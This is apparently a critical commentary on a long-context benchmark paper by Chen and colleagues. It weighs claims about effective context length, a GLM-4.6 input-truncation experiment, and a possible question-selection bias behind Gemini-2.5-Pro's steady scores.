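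Chen and colleagues conclude that training for long inputs helps more than making a model larger. In one of their examples, the Qwen3 model in the table with the longer window beats the slightly larger one by 3.4 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because models with 256k windows were allowed 32,000 tokens of reasoning, and those with 128k windows only 8,000. But the lead is almost the same when both models answer directly with a limit of 1,000 tokens, so the reasoning limit doesn't explain it. Other changes in training might explain it, since the models come from different releases.

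### How much of the advertised window works

Chen and colleagues use "effective context length" to mean the length at which a model can still understand and use its input. They argue that it is often shorter than the advertised window, but they don't calculate it for each model. One example is MiniMax-Text-01, which scores 45.0 despite a four-million-token window. This is weak evidence because a low overall score can also come from low baseline ability.

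Their experiment with GLM-4.6, which has an advertised context window of 198,000 tokens, is much better evidence. They ran the model twice, having it answer directly both times, and removed the middle of longer inputs to keep them within 190,000 tokens in one run and 120,000 in the other.

| Maximum input | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 tokens | 53.7 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |
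| 120,000 tokens | 54.0 | 52.3 | 46.2 | 38.7 | 34.1 |

In the 256k group, GLM-4.6 scored 34.1 with the shorter input and 2.6 with the longer one, although the longer one contained more of each document. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The model worked at around 128,000 tokens but broke down near 190,000, so its effective length in this test was between the two. Chen and colleagues therefore used the 120,000-token limit for the main results of GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2. In the 256k group, these three models received about half of each document, while Gemini-2.5-Pro received all of it.

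Most models scored lower on longer documents, but Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 74.5 in the 8k group and 71.8 in the 256k group. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that adding length up to 256k no longer challenges the best models. The result does show that Gemini can work with inputs of that size, but the way they chose the questions may have narrowed the gap between the groups. They normally kept a question only if at least one of the five drafting models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, got it wrong. If short documents tend to produce easier questions, this rule removed more questions from the 8k group and left harder ones behind. Asking Gemini the 8k questions again, with distractors added to bring the input up to 256k, would show how much length alone lowers its score.
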